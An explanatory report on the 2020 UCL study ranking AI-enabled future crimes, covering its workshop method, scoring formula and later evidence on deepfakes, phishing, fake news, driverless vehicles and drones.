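# Shane Johnson and the 2020 UCL ranking of AI-enabled crimes, from deepfakes to burglar bots

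## What did the 2020 study do, and how did it rank the crimes?

In August 2020 the journal *Crime Science* published "AI-enabled future crime", which ranked crimes that artificial intelligence might make possible, or make worse, within 15 years. Four computer scientists at University College London (UCL), Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, wrote the paper. In February 2019 they had brought together 31 people from universities, business and government for two days to rate a list of possible crimes, from faked video calls to small robots that get in through a letterbox. Faked audio and video ranked highest. UCL announced this result in a press release titled *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). A deepfake is AI-made audio, video or imagery that convincingly shows a person saying or doing something they did not.

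The researchers used the word "crime" loosely. They assumed that laws would adapt, so an act could go on the list even if no law yet forbade it. AI could play different parts in the offence. It might be the criminal's tool, as when a fraudster clones a voice, or the target, as when someone fools a face scanner. Sometimes it is only the context, as when a con man who needs no AI himself sells a worthless "AI" product to a buyer who believes in it.

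### The authors, the Dawes Centre and Shane Johnson

The Dawes Centre for Future Crime, a UCL centre that studies how technological, social and environmental change might open new opportunities for crime, paid for the research and helped to organise the workshop. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin reviewed the literature and organised the workshop, Griffin designed the rating analysis, and Caldwell and Griffin wrote the text. All four thought up threats, ran the sessions and collated the ratings. People often credit the ranking to the centre itself, which is less exact. The British politician Dean Russell wrote that the centre produced the report, and Greatrix, in *AI enabled future crime*, a September 2020 blog post from UCL's own Policy Impact Unit, placed the researchers inside the centre.

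Shane Johnson, who directs the centre, did not co-write the study but spoke for it in public. In UCL's press release, he justified such work by saying that policymakers should know about future threats early enough to act before new "crime harvests" occur. A crime harvest is a wave of offending that exploits a weakness in a new product or service before anyone fixes it. Ekblom, who worked at the Home Office, used the phrase in *Future Imperfect*, a magazine article from the winter of 2001/02, and credited it to the criminologist Ken Pease. His example was the mobile phone, which manufacturers designed without considering crime. Nobody tried to add security until after the harvest. Ekblom thought it was best to anticipate threats, second best to spot new ones quickly and spread the word, and worst to react after a harvest. He also warned that false alarms do harm too, which matters for a list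 of mostly hypothetical crimes.

Johnson was still making the argument in *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention* (Johnson, 2024), where he complained that academics, police and governments had so far only reacted to new kinds of offending. He cited estimates from the Crime Survey for England and Wales that online fraud and related offences now account for as many crimes as "traditional" ones do. The estimates are good evidence of how big a new field of crime can grow, but they don't show whether a forecast would have kept it small.

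Johnson and his UCL colleague Kate Bowers returned to the 2020 list in *Facing the Future of Crime*, an article in the July/September 2024 issue of *The Political Quarterly*. Its summary lists five crimes that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or sound) and related technology might aid: audio and video impersonation, driverless cars as weapons, phishing at scale, fake news and blackmail. These are five of the 2020 study's six crimes of high concern. The summary omits the sixth, the disruption of AI-controlled systems. It also gives no new ratings, so it shows that Johnson still found the categories useful four years later but does not independently test them. Bowers and Johnson also welcomed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries signed in November 2023, but thought such a step should ideally have come almost five years earlier, at about the time of the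 workshop.

UCL called the study the first in a series. The Police Foundation's *Crypto-currency enabled future crime* (2021) describes a later one, on cryptocurrency, for which the Dawes Centre again combined a literature review with a gathering of experts. Another, *A scoping study of crime facilitated by the metaverse*, by Gómez-Quintero, Johnson and colleagues, also drew on a structured group exercise.

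### The workshop

The researchers collected examples of AI and crime from academic papers, news reports, fiction and popular culture, using the last two as a gauge of what people were anxious about. They sorted the examples by technology and weakness, then reduced them to four workshop themes: patterns and predictions; fake content; snooping, biometrics and beating AI; and autonomous vehicles, robots and software.

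Of the 31 delegates, 14 came from universities, 7 from the private sector and 10 from the public sector, including the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Most worked in Britain, though three of the private-sector delegates came from Poland. UCL's press release described them all as experts in AI, but the paper's looser criterion was interest and expertise in the theme of AI and future crime. Some of the police and retail delegates presumably knew much more about offending than about machine learning.

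Each themed session opened with a briefing on the technology and on crimes the organisers had already identified. The delegates then split into six groups of four to six people, each with a mix of backgrounds, and rated those crimes and any they thought of themselves. They were asked to look up to 15 years ahead, to early 2034.

Each group gave every crime it considered four separate ratings:

- Harm is the damage to victims or to society, with terror counted as damage.
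- Criminal profit is how far the crime achieves what the criminal wants, whether that is money, terror or a ruined reputation.
- Achievability is how feasible the crime is, given the technology, data and skill it needs.
- Defeatability is how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. The name misleads, because a high score means that the crime is hard to defeat.

The groups had to judge harm on the assumption that the crime succeeds. Otherwise, a far-fetched crime would lose points twice, once under achievability and again under harm.

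### From sticky notes to a score

For the ratings the groups used a simplified form of q-sorting, a ranking method that the authors trace to a 1953 book by William Stephenson. Each group had one grid for each of the four ratings. A grid had 16 squares in seven columns, with heights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so that it looked like a rough bell curve. Delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and put it on a square, further right if it was worse (more harmful, say, or easier to carry out), and they could move the notes around as new crimes came up. The attraction of the method is speed. People concentrate on the few crimes that belong at the extremes and waste little time on the exact order of the middling ones. Afterwards the authors scored the columns from −3 on the left to +3 on the right. (The sample grid printed in *AI-enabled future crime* has made-up scores, and is not the work of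 any group.)

A full grid of this kind can only produce relative ratings. One crime has to get −3 for harm and another +3, whether all 16 would be catastrophic or all 16 are trivial. So a crime of "low" concern is one that ranked below others on the list. The label doesn't show how often the crime happens or mean that it is mild for its victims. AI-assisted stalking is in the low group, although the researchers accept that such crimes can be extremely damaging.

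A grid had room for 16 crimes, but 18 received ratings. Unless the groups started new grids for each session, which nothing in the paper suggests, no group can have rated every crime, and some of the averages must be based on ratings from fewer than six groups.

To get from grids to a ranking, the authors first merged crimes that they considered close enough, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and averaged the scores across groups. They then standardised the averages for each of the four ratings, so that 0 is the average for the crimes on the list and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Finally they combined the four numbers into one:

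score = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how bad it would be. The crime's score is the smaller of the two.

| Invented crime | Harm | Profit | Harm + profit | Achievability | Defeatability | Achievability + defeatability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
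| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Crime A is far more damaging than crime B, and its four ratings add up to 3.0 against B's 2.3. B still ranks higher because A is a little less likely than average to succeed, and the formula uses the lower of the harm and likelihood sums. A's score would stay at −0.5 even if its harm rating were higher. This makes some sense if the aim is to find crimes that are both likely and serious. Multiplying likelihood by impact, the more familiar way to calculate risk, would give misleading results with numbers centred on zero, because two negative sums would produce a positive score.

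Within each sum, though, a high rating can make up for a low one. A crime with an achievability of 2.5 and a defeatability of −1.0 gets 1.5 for likelihood, which is high for a crime the police could stop fairly easily.

### The list of crimes

The authors sorted the scores into eight bands to avoid suggesting more precision than they had. In the text they describe the crimes under three headings: high, medium and low.

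| Level of concern | Crime (alphabetical within each level) | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | AI-authored fake news | Propaganda that AI writes in many versions, apparently from many sources |
| High | Audio/video impersonation | Deepfakes for fraud, for access to secure systems or to discredit someone |
| High | Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Attacks on the AI behind power, traffic, food supply or finance |
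| High | Driverless vehicles as weapons | Terrorist attacks with self-driving vehicles |
| High | Large-scale blackmail | AI that combs personal data for weak points and tailors a threat to each victim |
| High | Tailored phishing | Messages fitted to each target, to extract passwords or plant malicious software |
| Medium | Autonomous attack drones | Drones under onboard AI control, alone or in swarms |
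| Medium | Data poisoning | Tampering with the data from which an AI system learns |
| Medium | Learning-based cyber attacks | AI that probes many computer systems at once for weaknesses |
| Medium | Market bombing | Trading meant to damage a competitor, a currency or an economy |
| Medium | Military robots | Battlefield robots in the hands of criminals or terrorists |
| Medium | Online eviction | Shutting people out of online services they depend on |
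| Medium | Snake oil | Selling sham products or services as AI |
| Medium | Tricking face recognition | Beating face checks on phones, at borders or in public places |
| Low | AI-assisted stalking | Following a person through social media or data from their devices |
| Low | AI-authored fake reviews | Automatic praise or abuse of a product or business |
| Low | Bias exploitation | Gaming the learned habits of search and recommendation algorithms |
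| Low | Burglar bots | Small robots that enter a home to fetch keys or open the door |
| Low | Evading AI detection | Hiding evidence from the AI tools that investigators use |
| Low | Forgery | Selling AI-made art or music under a false name |

The authors' text fixes only two exact positions. Audio/video impersonation came first of all and forgery came last.

The table has 20 rows, and UCL's press release also counted 20 crimes, but the authors state twice in the paper that they ended up with ratings for 18. They don't explain the difference. Perhaps two pairs of crimes shared a rating after the merging and got separate descriptions later, but that is a guess. It is therefore unclear whether each of the 20 has its own four ratings. The press release also made the process sound tidier than it was. According to the release, the researchers compiled the 20 crimes and the experts then ranked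 them, whereas in the paper the delegates could add crimes and the authors merged some afterwards.

### Limits that the authors admit

Caldwell and his co-authors acknowledged that the crimes were hard to compare because they differ a lot in scope. "Burglar bots" are a single device with one use, while "disrupting AI-controlled systems" covers anything from a power cut to a breakdown in food deliveries. The researchers also acknowledged that the ratings were loose enough for people to interpret them differently. For example, "profit" from a terrorist attack and "profit" from embezzlement are not really the same quantity, though the study placed both on the same grid.

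They were also unsure how to weigh the four ratings against each other, and called their solution only broadly indicative. The weighting can change the ranking. In the invented example above, A overtakes B if all four ratings are added up instead of taking the smaller sum. With only six groups, they had too little data to analyse why some groups rated a crime differently from others, but they did show how much the groups disagreed. In the chart in *AI-enabled future crime* that sets difficulty of defeat against harm or profit, the error bars give the interquartile range between groups, which is the spread of the middle half of their ratings.

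"AI-enabled future crime" suggests that current worries about election interference and disinformation shaped the discussions, and that some of these worries might prove passing or parochial. While the delegates were meeting, news broke of an AI text generator that its makers feared might be too dangerous to release. The paper cites this as support for the high achievability of fake news.

The paper acknowledges that nobody kept a systematic record of the discussions, so its explanations of why delegates found a crime worrying rely on the organising team's impressions. The same four people also drew up most of the list, chose the four ratings, briefed the delegates and decided which crimes to merge. This isn't improper in an exploratory exercise, but it left plenty of room for their own views to influence the findings.

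No suitable crime statistics exist to compare with the ranking. Maras, who directs the Center for Cybercrime Studies at John Jay College in New York, writes in *AI crime*, a January 2026 article for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, that we don't really know how pervasive AI crime is. She explains that there is no worldwide system for collecting or reporting data on it. Countries have not agreed on categories of AI crime, which data to gather or how to measure it, and she thinks shared definitions have to come first.

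Her own categories show how much two reasonable schemes can differ. She divides AI crime into offences against the machine, using the machine, in the machine (illegal content) and by the machine (crimes that autonomous AI systems commit themselves). The 2020 list has no entry for crimes by the machine or for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which Maras counts among crimes in the machine and which led to arrests in a 19-country police operation in 2025. Even good figures collected under her categories would not fit neatly into the study's 20.

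According to Maras, the remaining sources are court cases, government press releases and news reports. These can establish that a crime has happened and often how the offender did it, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. They also overrepresent crimes that reporters and officials find striking, as did some of the material the 2020 study used for its list.

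## Among crimes that deceive or exploit people, why did deepfakes rank first and forgery last?

Deepfakes and forgeries both pass off a machine's work as somebody's real words or art, yet the delegates ranked deepfakes first and forgery last. Much of the difference lies in who has to spot the fake. A parent or clerk who hears a cloned voice on the phone has a few seconds to decide and no particular reason to be suspicious, while the galleries and auction houses that check paintings have dealt with forgers for centuries. Voice cloning is also easy to repeat, because software that imitates one voice can imitate thousands.

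Six other crimes on the list also work by deceiving, pressuring or watching people. The table gives the ratings the authors stated in words, with a dash where they gave none.

| Crime | Level | Harm | Criminal profit | Achievability | Difficulty of stopping it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfakes | High | High | High, but the least high of the four | High | High |
| Tailored phishing | High | Just above average | High | High | High |
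| Large-scale blackmail | High | Average | High | Fairly low | High |
| AI-authored fake news | High | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |
| Snake oil | Medium | – | Potentially high | Extremely high | Low |
| AI-authored fake reviews | Low | Low | Low | – | – |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Low | – | – | – |
| Forgery | Low | Low | – | Low | – |

### Deepfakes

The delegates imagined fraudsters who pose as someone's child on a video call to elderly parents, callers who talk their way into secure systems, and fake footage of politicians behaving badly. Detection software had had some success by 2020, but the study's authors doubted this would last and saw too many ways for fakes to spread. They thought a change in people's habits might be the only effective defence. But once people learn to distrust recordings, anyone caught on a genuine one can call it a fake.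 The authors counted this as an indirect harm, alongside fraud and ruined reputations.

Later research supports their pessimism about detection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In one experiment they cite, listeners took AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, people recognised 10.7% of AI-made videos without warning labels and 21.6% with them. Detection tools do about 50% worse on deepfakes found in the real world than on the collections that researchers normally use to test them. Skilled offenders can also remove watermarks, the hidden signatures that some generators add. However, fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to spot than text or sound alone, and combining several imperfect defences may make up for the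 weaknesses of each.

There is much less evidence on distrust. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who worry that deepfakes could make court evidence less reliable, but this is a concern rather than a measured effect. The study's argument about genuine recordings is still a good one, but nobody has properly tested it.

Profit got the lowest of the four ratings because the authors expected individuals to be easier targets than institutions. In one famous case, however, criminals targeted a company. In February 2024 they used deepfakes of its employees in a virtual meeting to get a finance worker to transfer £20 million, according to the UK's National Assessment Centre (2026). American figures suggest such cases are rare. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints of internet crime, businesses reported a little over $30 million in losses for the whole year to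 AI-assisted email scams in which someone poses as an executive or other official to get money wired.

Individuals lost far more. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all the losses reported to it. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, averaging roughly $145,000 per complaint. People aged 60 or over made 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses. So the authors seem to have been right that individuals are the easier target but wrong to expect less profit from them. Losses have been smaller so far in the delegates' own example, "distress" scams, in which an offender may clone a relative's voice. These cost victims just over $5 million.

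These FBI figures don't separate deepfakes from AI-written chat, and investment scammers use both. They also depend on victims knowing that AI was involved. The FBI argues that many don't, because investment scams as a whole took more than $8 billion. An undercount is likely, but the gap between that total and the AI-related losses doesn't prove it, since many of the other scams may have used no AI. Bengio and colleagues, like Maras, warn that systematic data on these crimes is limited, and they add that embarrassed victims often don't report them.

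British officials describe a change in method more than a new wave of crime. The National Assessment Centre thinks criminals will almost certainly use more generative AI, but that for now it improves existing frauds and does not create entirely new ones. The National Crime Agency's *Online Harms* (2026), an assessment of organised crime online, found no evidence in the fraud reports of 2025 that the overall threat had changed substantially. Fraud with stolen card details rose by 22% in the first half of that year, which the agency attributed to the trade in compromised data. Burton (2025), in *AI and Serious Online Crime*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), judged criminals' use of AI to be at an early stage but accelerating substantially, especially in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. Deepfakes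 plainly belong near the top for how easy they are to use and how hard they are to stop, but the fraud figures are not enough to settle whether they belong in first place.

### Phishing and blackmail

Phishing messages seem to come from a trusted party, such as a bank. Offenders used to choose between sending one generic message to millions of people and carefully researching a single target. According to the study, AI would let them tailor messages to many people at once and learn from the replies which wording works best. Phishing was rated only just above average for harm because the usual aim is money.

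AI can now automate tailored phishing. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a phishing email that one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote from a profile that AI had also compiled. It praises a researcher's recent paper and invites them to join a project on AI-enabled cyber threats. The National Assessment Centre considers it highly likely that language models, together with ready-made phishing kits, are significantly increasing the volume and sophistication of phishing. The National Crime Agency adds that tailored emails help offenders get past filters. Only 803 of the FBI's 191,561 phishing complaints mentioned AI, but victims have little chance of noticing its use, because a well-written email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

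The delegates gave phishing a modest harm rating, which may be too low because some of the damage it does is recorded under other crimes. Phishing complaints to the FBI came with losses of about $1,100 each, which is consistent with a modest rating. But the National Assessment Centre says phishing is likely the most common first step in organised criminals' attacks on people and businesses in Britain, and that they use it to take over accounts or prepare other frauds. The FBI lists account takeovers separately, with $360 million in losses from only about 4,700 complaints.

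Blackmail is profitable only if finding compromising material costs less than the victim will pay. According to the study, AI would cut that cost by searching social media, emails and browser histories, so blackmailers could profit even if only a few of the people they threatened paid. Victims who fear exposure rarely go to the police, which makes the crime hard to stop. The delegates marked it down on achievability because it needs a lot of personal data and a combination of several AI techniques.

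Offenders have since found quicker methods, either fabricating the compromising material or tricking the victim into supplying it. Bengio and colleagues include threats to publish fake intimate images among the documented uses of AI. The FBI warned in 2025 of criminals who alter photos or videos as "proof of life" in virtual kidnappings, where they demand a ransom for someone they are not holding. The 2020 study mentioned faked evidence only as an addition to its main scenario, the mass search through personal data, which still looks difficult to carry out. Researchers who analysed more than 100 million posts from underground forums found that a lack of technical skill limits what cybercriminals gain from AI, according to Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools*.

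It is hard to say how much extortion now involves AI. Of the 89,129 extortion complaints the FBI counted, 1,764 involved AI. It also received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion (threats to publish someone's sexual images) but didn't say how many involved AI. In the usual pattern it describes, the offender poses as someone the victim's age and persuades them to send pictures, which doesn't require AI. British reports of financially motivated sexual extortion of children rose between 2024 and 2025, though the National Crime Agency thinks awareness campaigns very probably contributed to the rise. Blackmail now happens on a large scale, but mostly by simpler means than the study described.

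The "average" harm rating is harder to defend. People under 20 made 11,316 of the FBI's sextortion submissions and lost about $115 each, but that sum is a poor measure of the crime's seriousness. The FBI writes that shame and fear often stop victims from asking for help, and the delegates also expected victims to stay silent.

### AI-authored fake news

The delegates rated fake news as harmful because it might sway votes and crowd out real reporting. They rated it low for profit because it makes little money and its wider effects are uncertain. Fake news is now clearly easy to produce, so the main question is whether it changes people's minds.

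AI can be more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom discussed British policy issues by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, it was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

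The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had been practising against it disappeared. Accuracy mattered little, as participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

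Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found something similar with 3,996 Americans who each talked to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it. But people who had heard the case against the theory changed what they wrote in mock social media posts afterwards, while people who had heard the case for it hardly did. This counts against the fake news scenario, which needs readers to pass the story on. Instructing the models to give only accurate information also made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

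All these people had agreed to sit through a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three conditions: a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Since a chatbot can't force anyone into an argument, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Even strong effects fade, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they went back to their participants five to ten months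 later and the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The economics blogger Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the Democrats did better than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect an election and the Republicans might have done worse without the adverts. He also reports that only 1.7% of the voters contacted by one campaign's texting chatbots replied, which is more useful evidence. Getting attention is the hard part, and making text cheaper to produce does not solve it. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about the cost of distribution, and report that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading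 on social media is classed as AI-generated.

The harm rating therefore looks too high so far, at least where it rests on votes. None of these experiments tests the other worry, that large amounts of fake material push out real news. Fake news already rates below average for profit, and the study's formula uses the lower of its two sums, so even a moderate cut to the harm rating could take fake news out of the high group.

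### Snake oil, fake reviews and forgery

Selling fake AI products, or "snake oil", is the easiest crime on the list because the product doesn't have to work. "AI-enabled future crime" cited the fake bomb detectors that Iraq kept using as an example of how such fraud can fool a government. It rated AI snake oil a medium concern because education and due diligence were expected to defeat it once buyers had learned more. That may take longer than expected. In 2019 a sceptical buyer could reject many claims about AI as impossible. Real systems can now do much of what once sounded absurd, so buyers have to test the product, which takes more skill.

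Fake reviews use much the same technology as fake news but were ranked in the low group. The authors noted that people already write them by hand and that a campaign for or against one business does small, local damage. That is true of a single campaign, but the authors took economies of scale into account for phishing and blackmail, and a supplier of fake reviews could also achieve them by selling to thousands of businesses.

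Forgery came last for harm and for chances of success. AI could already produce digital images in roughly the style of a great painter, but a forger needs a physical object that will pass inspection in a gallery or auction room, and an image generator doesn't help with most of that. Better image models have not changed this for paintings.

This argument works less well for music, which the study put in the same category. A recording is already digital, so someone streaming a song released under a false name has no physical object to examine. The FBI's 2025 figures also give a small reason for doubt. Its category for intellectual property, copyright and counterfeiting had only 63 AI-related complaints, but they made up $10.1 million of the category's $26.7 million in losses. This 38% share is far higher than the 7% for investment scams, though with so few complaints, one or two large claims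 could explain it. The category also covers much more than forged art or music. Still, the last-place ranking seems better justified for oil paintings than for works sold as digital files.

### Stalking and the missing sexual imagery

The stalking category also includes coercive relationships and domestic abuse. The authors knew how damaging such crimes can be, but the harm rating was low because each offence focuses on one person, with "no meaningful scope for operating at scale".

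This measures scale by how many victims one offender can reach. A crime can also grow because a cheap tool lets many more people commit it, each against one victim. Complaints to the FBI may reflect this. AI came up in 3.5% of those about harassment and stalking, compared with 2.0% for extortion and 0.4% for phishing. The comparison is rough, since AI is easier to notice in a fake picture than in an email, and the figures don't show that AI has made stalking more common.

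Sexual imagery is a much clearer case. The study's list has no entry for child abuse material or for nonconsensual intimate images of adults. Bengio and colleagues describe tools that are free or cheap, need no expertise and allow anonymous use. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. The great majority of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, explicitly target women. Schools have reported pupils using them on classmates, and abusers use sexual deepfakes against their partners. There are many such offenders, though most may target only one person.

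Child sexual abuse material is also increasing. The National Crime Agency reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material, discovered 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025 and placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category. The foundation's confirmed reports of abuse material of all kinds rose by 7% to 312,030, partly because of photo-realistic AI imagery. The agency also describes how one London man posed online as a teenage boy and targeted thousands of children around the world, using an ordinary translation service to write to some of them.

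The study's reasons for ranking deepfakes first all concern people who believe what they see and hear. They leave out other harms from fake sexual images, many of which are deepfakes. A fake nude can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake, and abuse imagery of a child is harmful and illegal whether or not a camera was involved. Better detection would not remove these harms, and neither would a more sceptical public, the one defence the authors thought might work.

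## Why did driverless vehicles rank above military robots, drones and burglar bots?

Four crimes on the list need a machine that moves in the physical world, unlike deepfakes, phishing and fake reviews, which need only a computer. These four are spread over all three levels of concern. This table gives the ratings the authors put into words, with a dash where they gave none.

| Crime | Level | Harm | Criminal profit | Achievability | Difficulty of stopping it |
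| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Military robots | Medium | Potentially very high | Potentially very high | – | – |
| Autonomous attack drones | Medium | High | – | – | Low |
| Burglar bots | Low | Low | Low | Higher than for more ambitious robots | Fairly low |

Driverless vehicles reached the high group even though the delegates thought such attacks would be fairly easy to stop. The delegates also thought the attacks would be easy to carry out, and this high achievability offset the ease of stopping them in the formula's likelihood sum. With average achievability, the crime's score would have been below zero however harmful the attacks.

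Burglar bots were rated low on both harm and profit. A crime's score can never exceed the sum of those two ratings, so burglar bots would have stayed near the bottom however high their likelihood sum was. If military robots' harm and profit ratings were as high as the paper's description suggests, only the likelihood sum can have kept them out of the high group.

### Driverless vehicles as weapons

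Terrorists drove vehicles into crowds in Nice and Berlin in 2016 and in London, Barcelona and New York in 2017, so the method was fresh in people's minds when the delegates met. The study's authors pointed out that in most countries a vehicle is much easier to get than a gun or explosives, and that an attacker needs very little organisational support to use one. They expected automation to increase the threat by removing the need to recruit drivers. One person could then mount several attacks, or direct many vehicles at once.

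The paper also gives the main argument against this, which is that driverless cars would certainly have extensive safety systems. Overriding them would take technical skill and organisation, so an attack would be harder to mount than with an ordinary car. The delegates still rated it highly achievable, and the paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps they were picturing the early 2030s, when self-driving cars would be common. The recent attacks may also have made the scenario easy to imagine.

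The point about recruitment is weaker for lone attackers, who drive themselves and need no recruits. Automation might let them survive or strike again, but it would remove the method's appeal to them, which is that it takes no special skill.

The low rating for how hard the crime would be to stop is easier to accept, because barriers and traffic restrictions work the same way whether or not a vehicle has a driver. The authors suggested that crimes like this, which are very harmful but fairly easy to defeat, might be the best targets for spending on prevention.

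Fully driverless cars were "not yet on the road" in September 2020, as Greatrix put it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). By Waymo's count, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about nine-tenths of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its vehicles have also reached London, where one was in a collision with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road that June, according to O'Malley's (2026) essay on how driverless cars could affect British traffic.

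The safety systems that the authors expected do seem to work in ordinary traffic. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. This finding concerns accidents, so it doesn't show how well the cars would resist deliberate misuse.

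As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of anyone using a driverless vehicle as a weapon. One likely reason is that an attacker can't easily get control of one. The cars that run without a driver belong to taxi fleets, and the operator can see what happens inside. Waymo, for example, called the police after noticing two passengers handling an assault rifle during a ride (Landymore, *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle*, 2026). The self-driving systems in cars that people can buy still need a driver to supervise them (Carscoops, *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, 2026).

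This may change before the study's 15-year period ends in 2034. Tesla is pressing regulators to let it sell its fully autonomous Cybercab to the public, and Carscoops reports that some carmakers hope to offer full autonomy within five years. A privately owned driverless car might have no fleet operator monitoring it.

Criminals have already used robotaxis simply for transport. A burglary suspect in San Francisco rode to and from the scene in a Waymo with 29 cameras, and police had still made no arrest when Hughes (2026) wrote about it in *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo*. Bonk (2026), in *Police have yet to catch a thief who used a Waymo*, covers what appears to be the same theft, of yoga clothes, and notes that thieves had used robotaxis before. As a passenger, the suspect didn't have to defeat any safety system, but the case shows that a car's cameras don't guarantee a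 quick arrest.

An attack could also be mistaken for an accident. Europol, the European Union's police agency, expects that officers may have to work out whether a driverless car crashed because of a cyberattack or a malfunction, according to Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*. Such confusion could hide some sabotage, but probably not a terrorist campaign, since terrorists generally want people to know what they did.

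Broader research on terrorism also casts doubt on the high ranking. In a study of Islamic State and AI for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst-case scenarios more severe but adds only moderately to more likely ones, such as propaganda and planning, though they warn that small gains in efficiency can add up over time. A fleet of hijacked cars is a worst case. The high harm rating is reasonable, given the harm single drivers did in 2016 and 2017, but "highly achievable" looks wrong for now, and someone who can hire a van has little reason to try to break through a driverless car's security.

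### Military robots

The authors admitted that their ratings for criminal or terrorist use of battlefield robots were speculative. Armed forces keep their capabilities secret, and outsiders had little idea how advanced the technology was or how fast it was developing.

A report from Ukraine supports their caution. Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces allegedly sent ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar that cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without any human decision to strike. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the story became public only in June 2026. If the report is true, experts rating military robots in 2025 would not have known perhaps the most important fact about them.

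The claim may not be true. It comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer in the Ukrainian defence industry, who might benefit if people believe it. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no systems that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal also points out that drones working without a data link may leave no video feed or operator's log, so outsiders may never be able to confirm the test.

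The alleged users were soldiers, and there appears to be no public record of criminals or terrorists using an autonomous military robot. So far, criminals have mainly taken know-how from the battlefield. Members of Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign volunteer units to learn to fly attack drones, according to earlier reporting cited in Military Times' *How cartels are adopting drone tactics from Ukraine* (2025). The study's scenario, in which criminals or terrorists obtain military hardware, did not cover this kind of training.

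### Autonomous attack drones

When the study came out, criminals were already using radio-controlled drones to smuggle drugs into prisons, and drones had caused major disruption to transport. The authors thought violent crime with drones was still unusual. They worried that onboard AI would allow more complex attacks, possibly by swarms, and make arrests less likely because offenders would no longer have to stay within radio range. The delegates rated the potential harm high but thought physical barriers would protect many places.

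Armed groups had taken an interest in drones much earlier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, considered using unmanned helicopters but gave up after failed experiments. Islamic State began using drones in 2014 and had its own drone unit within two years, as Small Wars Journal's *Importing Warfare* (2026) recounts.

Since 2020, drone violence has become common in parts of Latin America. The conflict monitor ACLED has recorded roughly 670 armed-drone events in the region since 2018, more than 72% of them between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime's Weapon of Choice Across Latin America*. That is about 24 a month, up from about two a month over the previous seven years. Better reporting could account for some of this tenfold rise, but hardly all of it.

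Mexico has some of the best-documented cases. KEDT (2026) reports that in August 2024 the Mexican army acknowledged for the first time that cartels' bomb-dropping drones had killed soldiers. In Brazil, *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America*, by Amaya, describes footage from an October 2025 police raid in Rio de Janeiro that shows a bomb falling towards the security forces.

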